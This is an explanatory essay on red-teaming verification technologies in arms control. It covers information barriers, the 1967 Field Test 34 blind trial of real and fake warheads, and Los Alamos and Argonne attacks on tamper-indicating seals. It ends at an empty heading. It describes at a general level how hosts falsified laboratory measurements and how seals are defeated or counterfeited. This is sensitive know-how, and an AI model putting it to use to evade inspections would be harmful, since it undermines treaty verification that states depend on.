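# Red-team exercises for testing verification technologies against determined cheaters

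## What a red-team exercise tests, and the terms used

A red-team exercise is a test in which people act as an adversary and try to make a protective system fail. Armed forces and computer-security firms use them to find weaknesses before an enemy or a criminal does. In arms control, the adversary is the state under inspection, which signed the agreement, owns the building and may have helped design the equipment used to monitor it. States that limit their weapons depend on seals, cameras, radiation detectors and computers for evidence that the other side is complying. A red team tries to defeat this equipment before a real cheater does, so that its users learn how far they can rely on it.

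Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. At one of its own sites, it presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The visiting officials may not open the container or study the radiation it emits, because the warhead's design is secret and a full spectrum would reveal part of it. A detector next to the container is connected to a box with two lamps. The green lamp lights up, which means "warhead", and the officials have to decide whether to trust the result.

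The state that owns the site is the host, and the visitors are the inspector, often called the "monitoring party" or "monitor" in the technical literature. The verification system consists of the equipment, the procedures and the people who carry them out. The box with the lamps is an information barrier, which is hardware and software that measure a secret object and release only an agreed result. A defeat occurs when the system indicates compliance although the host broke the rule, for example when the green lamp lights up for a container full of scrap. A false alarm occurs when the system indicates a violation although the host complied, for example when the red lamp lights up for a real warhead.

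Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, simulated a simplified case of this kind in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. Their box counted gamma rays in one energy band and showed "Valid" when the count fell inside a window around the average for legitimate items. The two legitimate items gave about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second, three fakes gave 1,020, 1,700 and 1,750, and an empty container gave 5. With a window of two standard deviations on either side of the average, random variation put a legitimate item outside the window 8 or 9 times in a hundred. (Their table lists these rates in the wrong rows, apparently by mistake, so one fake seems to pass 92% of the time. The count rates rule that out.) A wider window would fail honest hosts less often, but if widened far enough it would also accept the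 two fakes with the highest counts.

Any measurement involves that trade-off between false alarms and defeats, and statistics can handle it. A cheating host is a different problem, because a host that knew the window would prepare a fake to suit it rather than use the three that Reinhardt and colleagues chose. The box would then pass the fake about as often as the real thing.

### Equipment with two suspicious owners

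The inspector may fear that the host has rigged the verification equipment to falsely indicate compliance, while the host may fear that the inspector has turned it into a spying device. Two separate checks address these fears. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* gives the usual definitions. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal secrets outside the agreement. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. Brotz summarizes both as a requirement that the equipment do what the parties agreed and nothing more.

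It matters who supplied the equipment. Under Brotz's rule, the supplier is whichever party last had sole control of it. A detector from a commercial catalogue therefore counts as host equipment if the host bought it and had it ready before the inspector arrived.

Satisfying one party is fairly easy, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. Once the host has certified it, the host does not want the inspector alone with it, since the inspector could add something, and the inspector has the same concern about the host. The information barrier makes this harder, because the layers that protect the host's secrets also hide most of what the inspector would need to confirm the declaration. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the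 host certify several identical copies and that the inspector pick at random which copy to use and which to take home and examine. Their proposal assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement, so it does not cover an uncommitted party, which is what a red team exists to study.

Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues note in *Authentication Procedures* (2001) that American specialists apply "authentication" to equipment, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it to data and calls the checking of equipment "vulnerability assessment". The American usage has become common in work on warheads.

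### Red teams, functional tests, role-plays and proofs

*Safeguards Information Assurance by Design*, by Blair and McCrory, adopts Sandia's definition of red teaming as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". "Authorized" means that the system's owner has given permission. "Adversary-based" is the most important term. According to Sandia's web page *Red Team Methodology*, it means that the team has to take account of the motives, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means of one or more particular adversaries. A team that hasn't been told which adversary it represents may still find flaws, but its results are hard to interpret.

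Three other exercises resemble red teaming closely enough that people confuse them with it.

A functional test establishes whether the device works when nobody interferes. For the box with the lamps, the testers place a known radiation source in front of the detector and see which lamp lights up. Every verification system needs such tests, but they are awkward to run on site. MacArthur and colleagues note that the proper test object for a warhead detector is several kilograms of weapons material, which has to stay in the host's facility, and that it is hard to imagine placing it in the machine without the host knowing which object it is. Even a perfect functional test is designed to find accidental faults. Roger Johnston, who led a team at Argonne National Laboratory that specialised in defeating security devices, complains in *Physical Security Maxims* (2008) that engineers "think systems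 fail stochastically, not through intelligent malicious intent". He calls his maxims somewhat tongue-in-cheek, but the point is serious. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that functional testing "will NOT detect" a hidden switch, a concealed function that makes the equipment work correctly under test and falsifies its results in use.

A role-play tests whether people can carry out the procedure. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, describes one in which some participants played the host and others the inspector. The two sides were soon in dispute. The inspectors had not expected to justify their authentication work to anyone, while the hosts expected an equal say in it, partly because a botched authentication could end in "wrongful non-verification", or a false alarm.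 No test of a detector would have uncovered this disagreement, which could have stopped a real inspection even if every instrument worked. A role-play that runs smoothly is evidence that the instruments resist tampering only if someone on the host's side was told to tamper with them.

"Red teaming" can refer to several kinds of exercise. Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) divides it into eight types, including penetration testing, in which a team tries to get past the controls of a working system, and gaming, in which players explore an adversary's choices in a simulated setting. Of these two, only penetration testing involves a physical or digital attack on the equipment. Sandia recommends gaming mainly for problems of human decision-making.

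A formal proof establishes whether a design meets a stated property, given certain assumptions. Reinhardt and colleagues state the ideal property of an information barrier in one line:

p(X | Y) = p(X)

Here X is the secret and Y is what the box displays. The equation requires that seeing the lamp not change the inspector's probabilities for the secret.

This one box shows how the four exercises differ. Suppose a fault leaves the green lamp on permanently. A lamp that never changes carries no information, so the box satisfies the equation exactly and a proof of secrecy would be valid, but every fake would pass. If the fault leaves the red lamp on instead, a red team that tries to get a fake accepted will fail every time and may report that the system held, even though the box wrongly flags every honest host. A functional test would expose either fault within minutes, but it would miss a hidden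 switch, which a red team with enough access might find. A role-play could go well with any of these boxes, because the players are rehearsing a procedure and may even use a dummy box.

Real systems have failed in the same way. When a laptop or phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up encryption keys. Researchers had proved security properties of this "4-way handshake" years before others found KRACK, a family of attacks that make a device reinstall a key already in use. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* later examined the case with Tamarin, a program that checks protocols mathematically. Models of the vulnerable handshake violated none of the properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires. The mathematics was correct, but those properties did not rule out the attacks, so the study proposed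 an additional one that catches them.

Cryptographers had met this difficulty earlier. The *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* of the Advanced Encryption Standard, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses DFC, a candidate cipher whose designers offered proofs of security against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of DFC. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but still held that it adds something to a new design. Their view seems right, since a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks at once, which no red team can do, while a red team can look for attacks outside that class.

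### What a defeat proves and what a failed attack proves

If a red team gets one fake past a verification device, the device has a weakness, no matter how many fakes it caught earlier. If the team fails, the exercise shows only that this team did not find a weakness with the access, time and money it had. There may be no weakness, or another team may quickly find one.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that in computer security "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". Security means that certain bad outcomes will never happen, and no observation made today can establish that. His example is a password of six lower-case letters that he had used at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This record is equally consistent with a good password and with a bad one that nobody has tried to guess. Johnston suspects that most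 security that appears to work is likewise weak but untested.

A red-team exercise gives better evidence about a system than uneventful use does, because someone has tried to defeat it. How much better depends on who tried. *Red Team Methodology* illustrates this with a diagram of two teams and three adversaries. Team A can imitate adversaries A and B, team B can imitate only adversary B, and neither can imitate adversary C. A system that survives both teams may still fall to C. The page also cautions that a team able to imitate an adversary may not use its full range in a given exercise. The client will never know unless somebody has written down what that adversary could do and recorded what the team did.

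Brotz suggests a way to quantify the results of such work. One organisation makes altered versions of a circuit, and another tries to identify them "blind", without being told which are which. The share of altered circuits it catches and the share of sound ones it correctly passes measure how good the inspection method is. These rates are useful for comparing methods, but they apply only to the alterations the first organisation thought of, and a cheating state could use others.

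A failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure, and how much it should raise confidence depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Nor does every imaginable attack call for a countermeasure. Herley is mainly worried that safeguards will accumulate, because each newly imagined attack becomes a reason to add one, while no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. The parties to verification cannot afford to keep adding safeguards for long. Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it provides, and they expect confidence to approach 100% without reaching it, however much the parties spend. They regard where to stop as a policy decision.

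A defeat proves a weakness only under the conditions of the attack. If a red team defeats a seal after a week alone with it and its drawings, the result shows what a host could do with the same access, which the treaty may not allow. In arms control, however, generous access is often the realistic assumption, because the equipment stands in the host's own building. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the inspector finds it extremely difficult to keep control of anything there.

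### Scope, budget and the questions to ask

A red team's scope is which parts it may attack, which kinds of attack it may use and what access it receives. Its budget is the money, time, skill and equipment it has. Scope and budget can vary separately. For example, a team with a large budget may be allowed to attack only the software.

Both have to be measured against the adversary. Blair and McCrory reproduce a table that combines attacker profiles from the IAEA with Sandia's own scale of threats. Four of its eight profiles show the range:

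| Attacker | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Nuclear engineering knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational hacker | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |
| Disgruntled employee | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Militant opponent of nuclear power | Months to years | Tens | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Nation state | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |

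For a bank or a power station, the choice of row is debatable. Blair and McCrory warn that a team imitating too strong an adversary will recommend needless and costly protection, while one imitating too weak an adversary may leave the system exposed. In treaty verification the host is a state, so the bottom row applies, but hardly any red team has years to work and hundreds of specialists. Sandia concedes that even teams attacking in realistic conditions will usually have less time to prepare than real adversaries. Organizers can reduce this gap but not eliminate it, for instance by giving the team design documents that a real attacker would need months to acquire.

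A narrow scope can weaken a red-team exercise more than a small budget can, because the people who set the scope are often the people whose system is under attack. In *Philosophy on Vulnerability Assessments*, Johnston criticizes conventional security reviews for, among other faults, insisting on "letting the good guys define the problem". He was recommending his own team's method, so his criticism should be read with some caution, but Sandia similarly advises managers to make sure that the rules of engagement are not too limiting.

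To identify these conditions in a particular case, a reader can ask several questions. Who attacked the system, and did they have an interest in the outcome? Sandia advises managers to ask a prospective team whether it has a conflict of interest with the programme, and then how it knows. What was the team allowed to do, and which parts of the system were off limits? How much money, time and skill did the attack require? This matters most when the attack succeeds, because an attack that takes a technician an hour threatens a treaty in a way that one requiring a ten-year state programme may not. What did the team find, and could another team reproduce it?

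A red-team exercise can support claims only about the attackers and conditions it tested. For example, evaluators may be able to report truthfully that three engineers failed to open a seal in a week without leaving a mark. No exercise can justify calling the seal "tamper-proof", because that is a claim about every present and future attacker.

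## The 1967 American test with real and fake warheads

In 1967 the US government took apart 40 of its nuclear weapons while American officers, acting as foreign inspectors, tried to tell them from 32 fakes. The exercise, Field Test 34, measured how often the inspectors caught a fake and how many secrets they were shown. Aftergood, in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, calls it "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons, although its documentation exceeds a thousand pages. The fullest public account is the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the declassified first volume of the final report.

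The test was part of Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran jointly from 1963 to find out whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. Soviet negotiators had dismissed earlier American offers to give up weapons-grade uranium as "not disarmament", so in a 1965 speech at the United Nations, Ambassador Goldberg proposed that both countries also destroy a substantial number of warheads under observation. The United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union 40,000. Before admitting Soviet inspectors, American officials wanted to test what the inspectors would learn and whether they would be convinced.

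In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written a month after the test ended, staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons plants, called the test's value doubtful. They had expected few surprises. The government had also decided that it would be "immaterial" whether the two countries destroyed real weapons, as long as the agreed amounts of material were transferred.

### Weapons, fakes and inspectors

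No American plant carried out every stage of dismantlement, so the organizers used four. Workers at Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, recovered the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recovered the uranium. Paducah, in Kentucky, disposed of the cases and other non-nuclear parts. Inspectors toured the plants before and after each batch but never watched the dismantling. They saw only what went in and what came out, so a host could cheat by sending in objects that were not weapons or by handing over less material than it claimed.

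The Defense Department supplied 26 inspectors. All but one were serving officers, and all had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in eight teams of two or four men. Plant employees played the dishonest host and carried out every deception.

The weapons arrived in four identical batches of 18, each with ten real weapons of five types and eight fakes of four types. Every fake contained some plutonium or uranium, so detecting radiation was not enough to show that a weapon was real. The organizers graded the fakes by difficulty. Looking inside the practice bomb would reveal that it was fake. The artillery shell contained the wrong kind of uranium, which an instrument able to identify isotopes should have detected. An X-ray would show that parts were missing from the training version of a real bomb. The last fake, a rebuilt warhead section from the Hawk missile, resembled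 an advanced fission weapon, and the organizers expected it to pass every inspection.

Teams worked at one of four levels of access, each adding to the one below. After examining an object, a team had to call it real or fake. The scoring rule favored the host, because an object counted as real unless the team could give a reason for doubting it. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission attended every inspection and listed each piece of classified information on view, whether or not the inspectors noticed it. On average, the inspectors noticed 56% of it. After the test, a panel of anonymous experts scored how valuable the information at each level would be to a foreign country.

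| Access level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called real | Classified items exposed | Experts' score for the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Examine the outside, with markings and access doors taped over; record weight and dimensions | 3% | 85% | 34 | 8.6 |
| A2 | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 41 | 18.1 |
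| A3 | Also take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers, which identify radioactive materials | 53% | 92% | 60 | 27.4 |
| A4 | Also study X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 112 | 97.2 |

The item counts cover the whole exercise at each level, including the plant tours. Teams correctly judged between 7 and 17 of the 18 objects in a batch.

### What the planted fakes revealed

Teams at the lowest level accepted 85% of the real weapons and caught 3% of the fakes, while teams at the highest level accepted 95% and caught 62%. A demonstration with only real weapons would have made the two procedures look almost equally good. Only a blind trial with planted fakes can measure how often teams catch them. Testers could use the same design on other verification systems, including prototypes for checking how states use AI.

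In Field Test 34, the inspectors also had to decide whether the four plants were genuine. They correctly concluded that they were, but the test included no sham plants, so it did not show whether the inspectors would have recognised one.

Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) and *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) report the share of all calls that were correct, which rose from 48% at the lowest level, A1, to 80% at the highest. That share depends on the mix of objects. Ten of every 18 were real, so an inspector who called everything real without looking would have scored 56%, higher than the teams at A1.

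With separate rates for real and fake objects, it is possible to work out how much a verdict is worth. The odds that an object is real, after a team has called it real, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(called real | real) / P(called real | fake)

At A4 this ratio is 0.95 / 0.38, or 2.5. If an object was initially judged equally likely to be real or fake, a favorable verdict from a team with X-rays would raise the chance that it was real to about 71%. At A1 the ratio is 0.85 / 0.97, slightly below one, so a favorable verdict was no evidence that an object was real. Teams at that level called real weapons fake more often than they called fakes fake, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that many of their calls were guesses.

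These percentages come from only 32 judgments of fakes at each level. The teams got 1, 13, 17 and 20 of them right at A1, A2, A3 and A4 respectively. If the judgments were independent, the true rate behind the 62% could be between about 45% and 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because eight teams judged the same four designs repeatedly, so their judgments were not fully independent. The increase from A1 to A2 is too large to be due to chance, but the increase from A3 to A4 could be.

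### What each level of access cost

Each increase in access caught more fakes and exposed more secrets, but by very unequal amounts. Moving from A1 to A2 caught 12 more fakes out of 32 and exposed seven more classified items. Adding X-rays to the A3 instruments caught three more fakes and exposed 52 more items, and the experts' score more than tripled. The item counts exaggerate the jump somewhat, because the specialists counted a secret again when it appeared at another stage. Teams at A4 saw 60 different secrets, against 33 at A1. Even so, the X-rays exposed too much for the few extra fakes they caught. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff observed that the plates revealed a great deal of design information and still did not assure inspectors that they were looking at actual weapons.

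There was less agreement about the cheaper steps. The commission's staff wrote that even a Geiger counter revealed "extremely sensitive" information, particularly about some of the thermonuclear weapons. The expert panel ranked the location of radioactive material below the external features of a weapon because it assumed that foreign governments already knew roughly where the material was. The panel's scores are a rough guide to the damage, since members gave personal opinions influenced by their backgrounds. Weapon designers rated design features highly, while intelligence specialists gave more weight to features that an enemy could counter.

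Plant tours accounted for 21 of the 34 classified items exposed at the lowest level, because tools, fixtures and shipping containers matched the parts they were made for. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty containers that were not themselves classified. One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area, and analysis of it revealed another secret. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with universal tools, masked weapons and blended uranium would cut the number of exposed items at the four levels from 34, 41, 60 and 112 to 1, 3, 5 and 59. The fourth total would remain high because X-rays at that level showed the weapon itself.

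The agency still saw no good compromise between secrecy and certainty. For a government determined to protect its secrets, it recommended the lowest level of access, but admitted that inspectors would then have very little reason to believe the demonstration. For a government that wanted reasonable certainty, it recommended complete access to the dismantling. Nobody tried complete access in the field. Instead, five teams from the commission's laboratories studied booklets describing each object. Given the information that full access would provide, they identified everything correctly, and the expert panel scored that information at 445, more than four times the figure for X-rays. A perfect result on paper is weaker evidence than a field result, and some participants remained only 99% convinced that the weapons would explode with full force. The commission's staff thought that only firing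 a weapon could settle the matter, and they considered doing so neither acceptable nor sensible. Information barriers were a later attempt to avoid having to choose between secrecy and certainty.

### Cheating in the laboratory

The government had decided that the amounts of uranium and plutonium were what counted, so the weak point was the laboratory that measured them. Inspectors could watch technicians analyse samples of the recovered material or, at a higher level of access, do much of the work themselves. The host owned the equipment in both cases. Technicians distorted the results by tampering with instruments and switching materials.

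The hosts cheated in 187 of 504 operations on samples, and the inspectors detected 7 of these deceptions, or about 4%. A detection counted only if the team identified how the host had cheated. Most of the seven detections came from broken equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before, without realizing the significance of the remark. The organizers then brought in three professional scientists employed by the contractor that ran Oak Ridge. The scientists detected none of the 12 deceptions they faced.

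The agency nevertheless described 4% as "a substantial risk for the evader". This has some merit, because a host that cheats repeatedly takes the risk each time, and at 4% per attempt it would have about an even chance of being caught after 18 attempts. But the organizers corrected the faults behind several of the detections during the test, and a well-prepared host would have faced a lower risk, perhaps a negligible one. The agency itself concluded that a host could easily deceive inspectors in a laboratory it controlled.

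The uranium deceptions overstated the uranium-235 by about 2%. Specialists who met after the test thought that a host could overstate it by 5% before skilled analysts would probably notice. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, a 5% overstatement would hide a shortfall of nearly 3,000 kilograms. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. This seems to expose less classified information than X-raying warheads, since teams that performed the analyses saw no more classified items than teams that only watched. However, the test did not include a laboratory run by the inspectors.

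### Easy fakes, informed inspectors and old instruments

The 62% detection rate at the highest level depended on how difficult the American organizers chose to make the fakes, so it does not estimate how often inspectors would have caught a Soviet deception. If each fake had first become detectable at the level the organizers intended, the detection rates at the four levels would have been 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Four fakes as good as the Hawk was meant to be could have brought every rate close to zero, and a state that wanted to keep its warheads would have no reason to present the three weaker ones. The differences between the teams' results and these planned rates are more informative. The teams did better than expected at A2 and worse at A4, where X-rays should have exposed the training bomb every time.

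The inspectors were also looking at their own country's weapons. Many had worked with nuclear weapons, and their ten days of training included a refresher on American designs. Soviet inspectors would have lacked that knowledge and would probably have accepted more fakes or rejected more real weapons. Greater expertise might have partly offset this, since some of the officers could not interpret unusual gamma readings. But expertise did not help much in the paper exercise, in which the laboratory teams caught 58% of the fakes at A4, slightly fewer than the officers had.

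Better instruments might change the results more. In 1967 heat and humidity upset the gamma spectrometers, and components inside the weapons blocked some of the radiation. In 1989 a visiting American team placed a high-resolution detector beside a missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and, as Cliff and colleagues recount, identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in about 20 minutes. The Soviet hosts let the team keep the full spectrum and did not try to hide classified properties. The measurement still did not prove what the object was, and Anderson and colleagues mention a suggestion that it was not a warhead.

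## Seals attacked at Los Alamos and Argonne

After an inspector establishes that a container holds a warhead, the inspector leaves and the container stays with the host. Unless the inspector can later tell whether anyone has opened it, the next visit must verify the contents again. Inspectors therefore close such containers with tamper-indicating seals, record each seal's identity and examine it when they return. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If the seal is intact, the inspector concludes that nobody has touched the material. Inspectors also seal the equipment they leave behind.

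A seal records entry but does not delay an intruder, as a lock does, or summon guards, as an alarm does. It may be a loop of wire that anyone could cut, as long as the cut shows afterwards. As Johnston points out in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a tamper-proof seal would defeat its own purpose by retaining no evidence of an attempt. The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a wire loop that closes inside a copper and brass cap. The marks that identify it are on the inner surfaces, where a counterfeiter cannot see them without opening the cap.

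Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, count a seal as defeated only when someone reaches the protected object and leaves no evidence that the inspection procedure for that seal could detect. The intruder may close the original seal again or replace it with a counterfeit. Tearing the seal off does not count, because the inspector will notice that it is missing. The result depends on the inspection as well as the hardware, since an inspector who takes the seal apart may find tampering that a hurried glance would miss.

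### The attackers and their results

Roger Johnston headed the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, from 1992, and later led the team at Argonne. The Los Alamos laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) names Johnston and three other attackers and lists government agencies and private companies as their sponsors.

Other laboratories tested seals more conventionally. *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report* (Horton and Waddoups, 1993) describes how Sandia set requirements for seals at US Energy Department sites, then ran environmental and physical tests against them. Johnston's team started from the intruder's point of view and tried simple methods first. In a 2006 talk in Moscow, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston described the steps: talk to the junior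 staff who use the seal, play with samples, brainstorm, then develop the most promising attacks and practice them.

The seals included commercial and government designs, from adhesive tape to electronic devices, and most were in wide use. Their prices varied by a factor of 10,000. Johnston estimated that more than 5,000 types of seal existed, and the published accounts give no rule for choosing the ones attacked.

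The team had reported on 79 seal designs before it raised the total to 94 in 1996. By 2002 it had demonstrated 289 attacks on 198 designs, according to Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. By 2006 the total was 244 designs. In every tally, the team had defeated all the seals with simple methods.

| | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Seal designs studied | 94 | 244 |
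| Successful attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Designs defeated by simple methods | 100% | 100% |
| Average time per attack | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes (median 43 seconds) |
| Average cost of a first attack | $56 | $78 (median $5) |

These times assume one well-practiced person working alone. The 2006 times include only the minutes spent at the container, not earlier work such as making a counterfeit. Devising a successful attack took 2.3 hours on average, with a median of 12 minutes, but becoming proficient often took much longer. Once an attacker had the tools, repeating the attack on another seal of the same kind cost an average of 62 cents.

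None of the 244 designs survived. If they had been a random sample, this would suggest that at most about 1% of all designs could withstand such a team. Nothing indicates that the sample was random, but the result is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of seals.

### Nuclear seals and expensive seals

Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. Johnston wrote that even these had not required a sophisticated attack. A year earlier, *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) had given a more cautious figure of "at least 20" in nuclear use. The team used "safeguards" both for a country's protection of its own material and for treaty inspections, so the 46 may include seals that were not used in treaty inspections. The tallies also do not identify the models, so they do not show whether the IAEA's copper and brass seal was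 among those defeated.

More expensive seals did hardly any better. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports a correlation of 0.10 between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat time. Each extra dollar corresponded to 0.3 more seconds. Defeat time was also only very weakly correlated with the level of technology (0.19). Johnston attributes this to electronic seals having more parts to attack and to inspectors trusting the electronic reader too much. If the reader indicates that a seal is good, they accept it even when it is obviously damaged.

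This comparison is limited by thin early evidence on electronic seals, which made up only three of the 94 seals in the 1996 tally. Figures from a team that tries simple attacks first also show only how quickly those attacks defeat a seal, not how the seals would compare if their makers removed the weaknesses.

### Failures of the device and failures of procedure

Johnston, who wrote that defeating seals is "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware", counted at least 105 ways to do it, most of them in ten categories. Some attacks exploit the device. An intruder may open the seal without damaging it, repair the damage afterwards, or interfere with the electronics of the seal or its reader. Other attacks exploit the procedure and would work even on a perfect device. An insider may attach the wrong seal, leave the door open a crack before sealing it, or alter the inspection record. Counterfeiting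 exploits both the device and the procedure, since a copy only has to be good enough to pass the inspector's examination.

A lawsuit over voting machines in New Jersey produced independent examples of both kinds, none of which a stronger seal would have fixed. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who served as an expert witness, found that seals were sometimes missing and that inspection records were incomplete. *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that counties tended to reuse serial numbers, so an attacker could obtain a fresh seal with the right number. An attacker could also remove the cover over the circuit board without disturbing the seal.

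The state responded by adding more seals for the November 2008 election: tape, a wire seal and a screw cap. Johnston and Garcia had already described all of these general types as easy to defeat, as Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* recounts. Appel found that he could easily defeat the new seals too, and in January 2009 the state told the court that it was replacing them with others, according to Freedom to Tinker. His success matters because he was outside Johnston's team and had previously read about such attacks but never tried one.

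Johnston identified one underlying weakness in the seals themselves. Conventional seals often detect an intrusion well enough, but they must then preserve the evidence, such as a cut wire or an alarm stored in a chip, until an inspector arrives. Before then, the intruder can hide or erase the evidence, or substitute a fresh seal.

### Cheap remedies and a different kind of seal

About 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures. Another 27% had feasible but harder ones, according to Argonne. Some countermeasures slightly changed the seal, but more of them changed how people installed and inspected it. Inspectors could carry a genuine seal for comparison, which most did not do. Users could stop discarding old seals where a counterfeiter might collect them for parts. Trainers could show inspectors examples of the most likely attacks. For adhesive seals, *Choosing Seals* (2006)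 recommends cleaning and feeling the surface before installation, in case someone has treated it to keep the seal from sticking properly.

The team used one of the oldest kinds of seal, an impression in clay, to show the value of a comparison sample. They made counterfeits from materials available thousands of years ago and asked volunteers to pick them out. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. They also raised too many false alarms, although they knew that counterfeits were a small minority. The counterfeit impressions had shrunk by 7.5% or 9.5% on average, depending on the casting material, so anyone who knew to compare sizes side by side could have spotted them.

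Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco report that such simple improvements were "almost never implemented". In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia describe managers who were alarmed by an attack, relaxed on hearing that a simple countermeasure existed, and then never introduced it. Manufacturers feared that publicizing countermeasures would draw attention to weaknesses in their products.

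Johnston's more ambitious proposal was an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret showing that nobody has opened the container, rather than evidence that someone has. The seal erases the secret as soon as it detects an intrusion, so the intruder has nothing to hide and does not know what to put in a counterfeit.

The team's prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. When installed, it generates a random key, which the inspector's side also knows. When someone opens the container, the device calculates a two-letter code from the key and the current time, displays both, and erases the key. Inspectors who open the container at noon expect the code for noon. A cheater who opened it the night before has seen only the code for that minute and can no longer calculate the one for noon. Two letters allow 676 combinations, so a guess would occasionally succeed. A four-byte secret reduces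 the chance to 1 in 4.3 billion.

The design still relies on the sensor, because a seal that fails to detect an intrusion will not erase anything. The team that described the merits of these seals also invented them. It had complained that people with a stake in a product often assess it and find few vulnerabilities, and by that standard someone else should attack the Time Trap.

### Whether the attacks would work outside the laboratory

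Manufacturers and users can object that laboratory attackers have practice samples and plenty of time, and that they face an inspector who follows a poor procedure. If so, the tallies might exaggerate the danger in the field.

The objection about samples is weak. Most manufacturers gave away samples, while sponsors often gave Johnston's team only one seal and wanted it back undamaged. A state under inspection would have seals on its premises for years.

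A host also has more time than a thief breaking into a truck. It may have a sealed container to itself for months between inspections, so even the slowest attack in the 1996 tally, at 125 minutes, would be fast enough. Johnston's attacks needed only one person, while a state can assign hundreds of specialists, and most of the tools could come from a hardware store and a machine shop. In these respects, the laboratory conditions understated what a host could do.

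The objection about inspectors has more force. Johnston and Garcia graded each defeat by the inspection it could survive:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
- Type 2 also survives an unusually careful look at the outside.
- Type 3 survives a careful examination of the inside as well.
- Type 4 survives state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

The team placed about 43 of the 289 defeats (15%) in type 4 because they knew of no method that would reveal them, though they acknowledged that nobody can prove none exists. A better inspection could in principle have exposed the other 85%. The critics are therefore partly right, but their point supports the team's main recommendation to improve the inspections, and it does little to help a user who keeps the poor procedure.

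A more serious gap is the shortage of blind tests, in which inspectors have to find attacked seals among untouched ones. Sponsors seldom paid for these tests and were usually content with a demonstration or a description. Many seals were therefore counted as defeated based on the attackers' judgment of what an inspector would miss. When inspectors did take part, managers often sent their best people, who were on high alert, which probably made detection more likely than in routine use.

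In one small blind test, 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference on seals examined food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is a much easier target than a good safeguards seal, so the result cannot be applied to nuclear inspections. Measuring the detection rate for safeguards seals would take a blind trial like Field Test 34.

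Users can also point out that a seal is only one layer of protection. Los Alamos noted in 1997 that defeating one seal does not mean a whole security programme has failed. At a bank or a weapons store, an intruder also has to get past fences and guards, but under a treaty the guards work for the host. Inspectors may have to watch while the host's employees attach the seal, which gives those employees a chance to leave it partly open or swap it for another. Johnston noted in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament.

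### Newer seals

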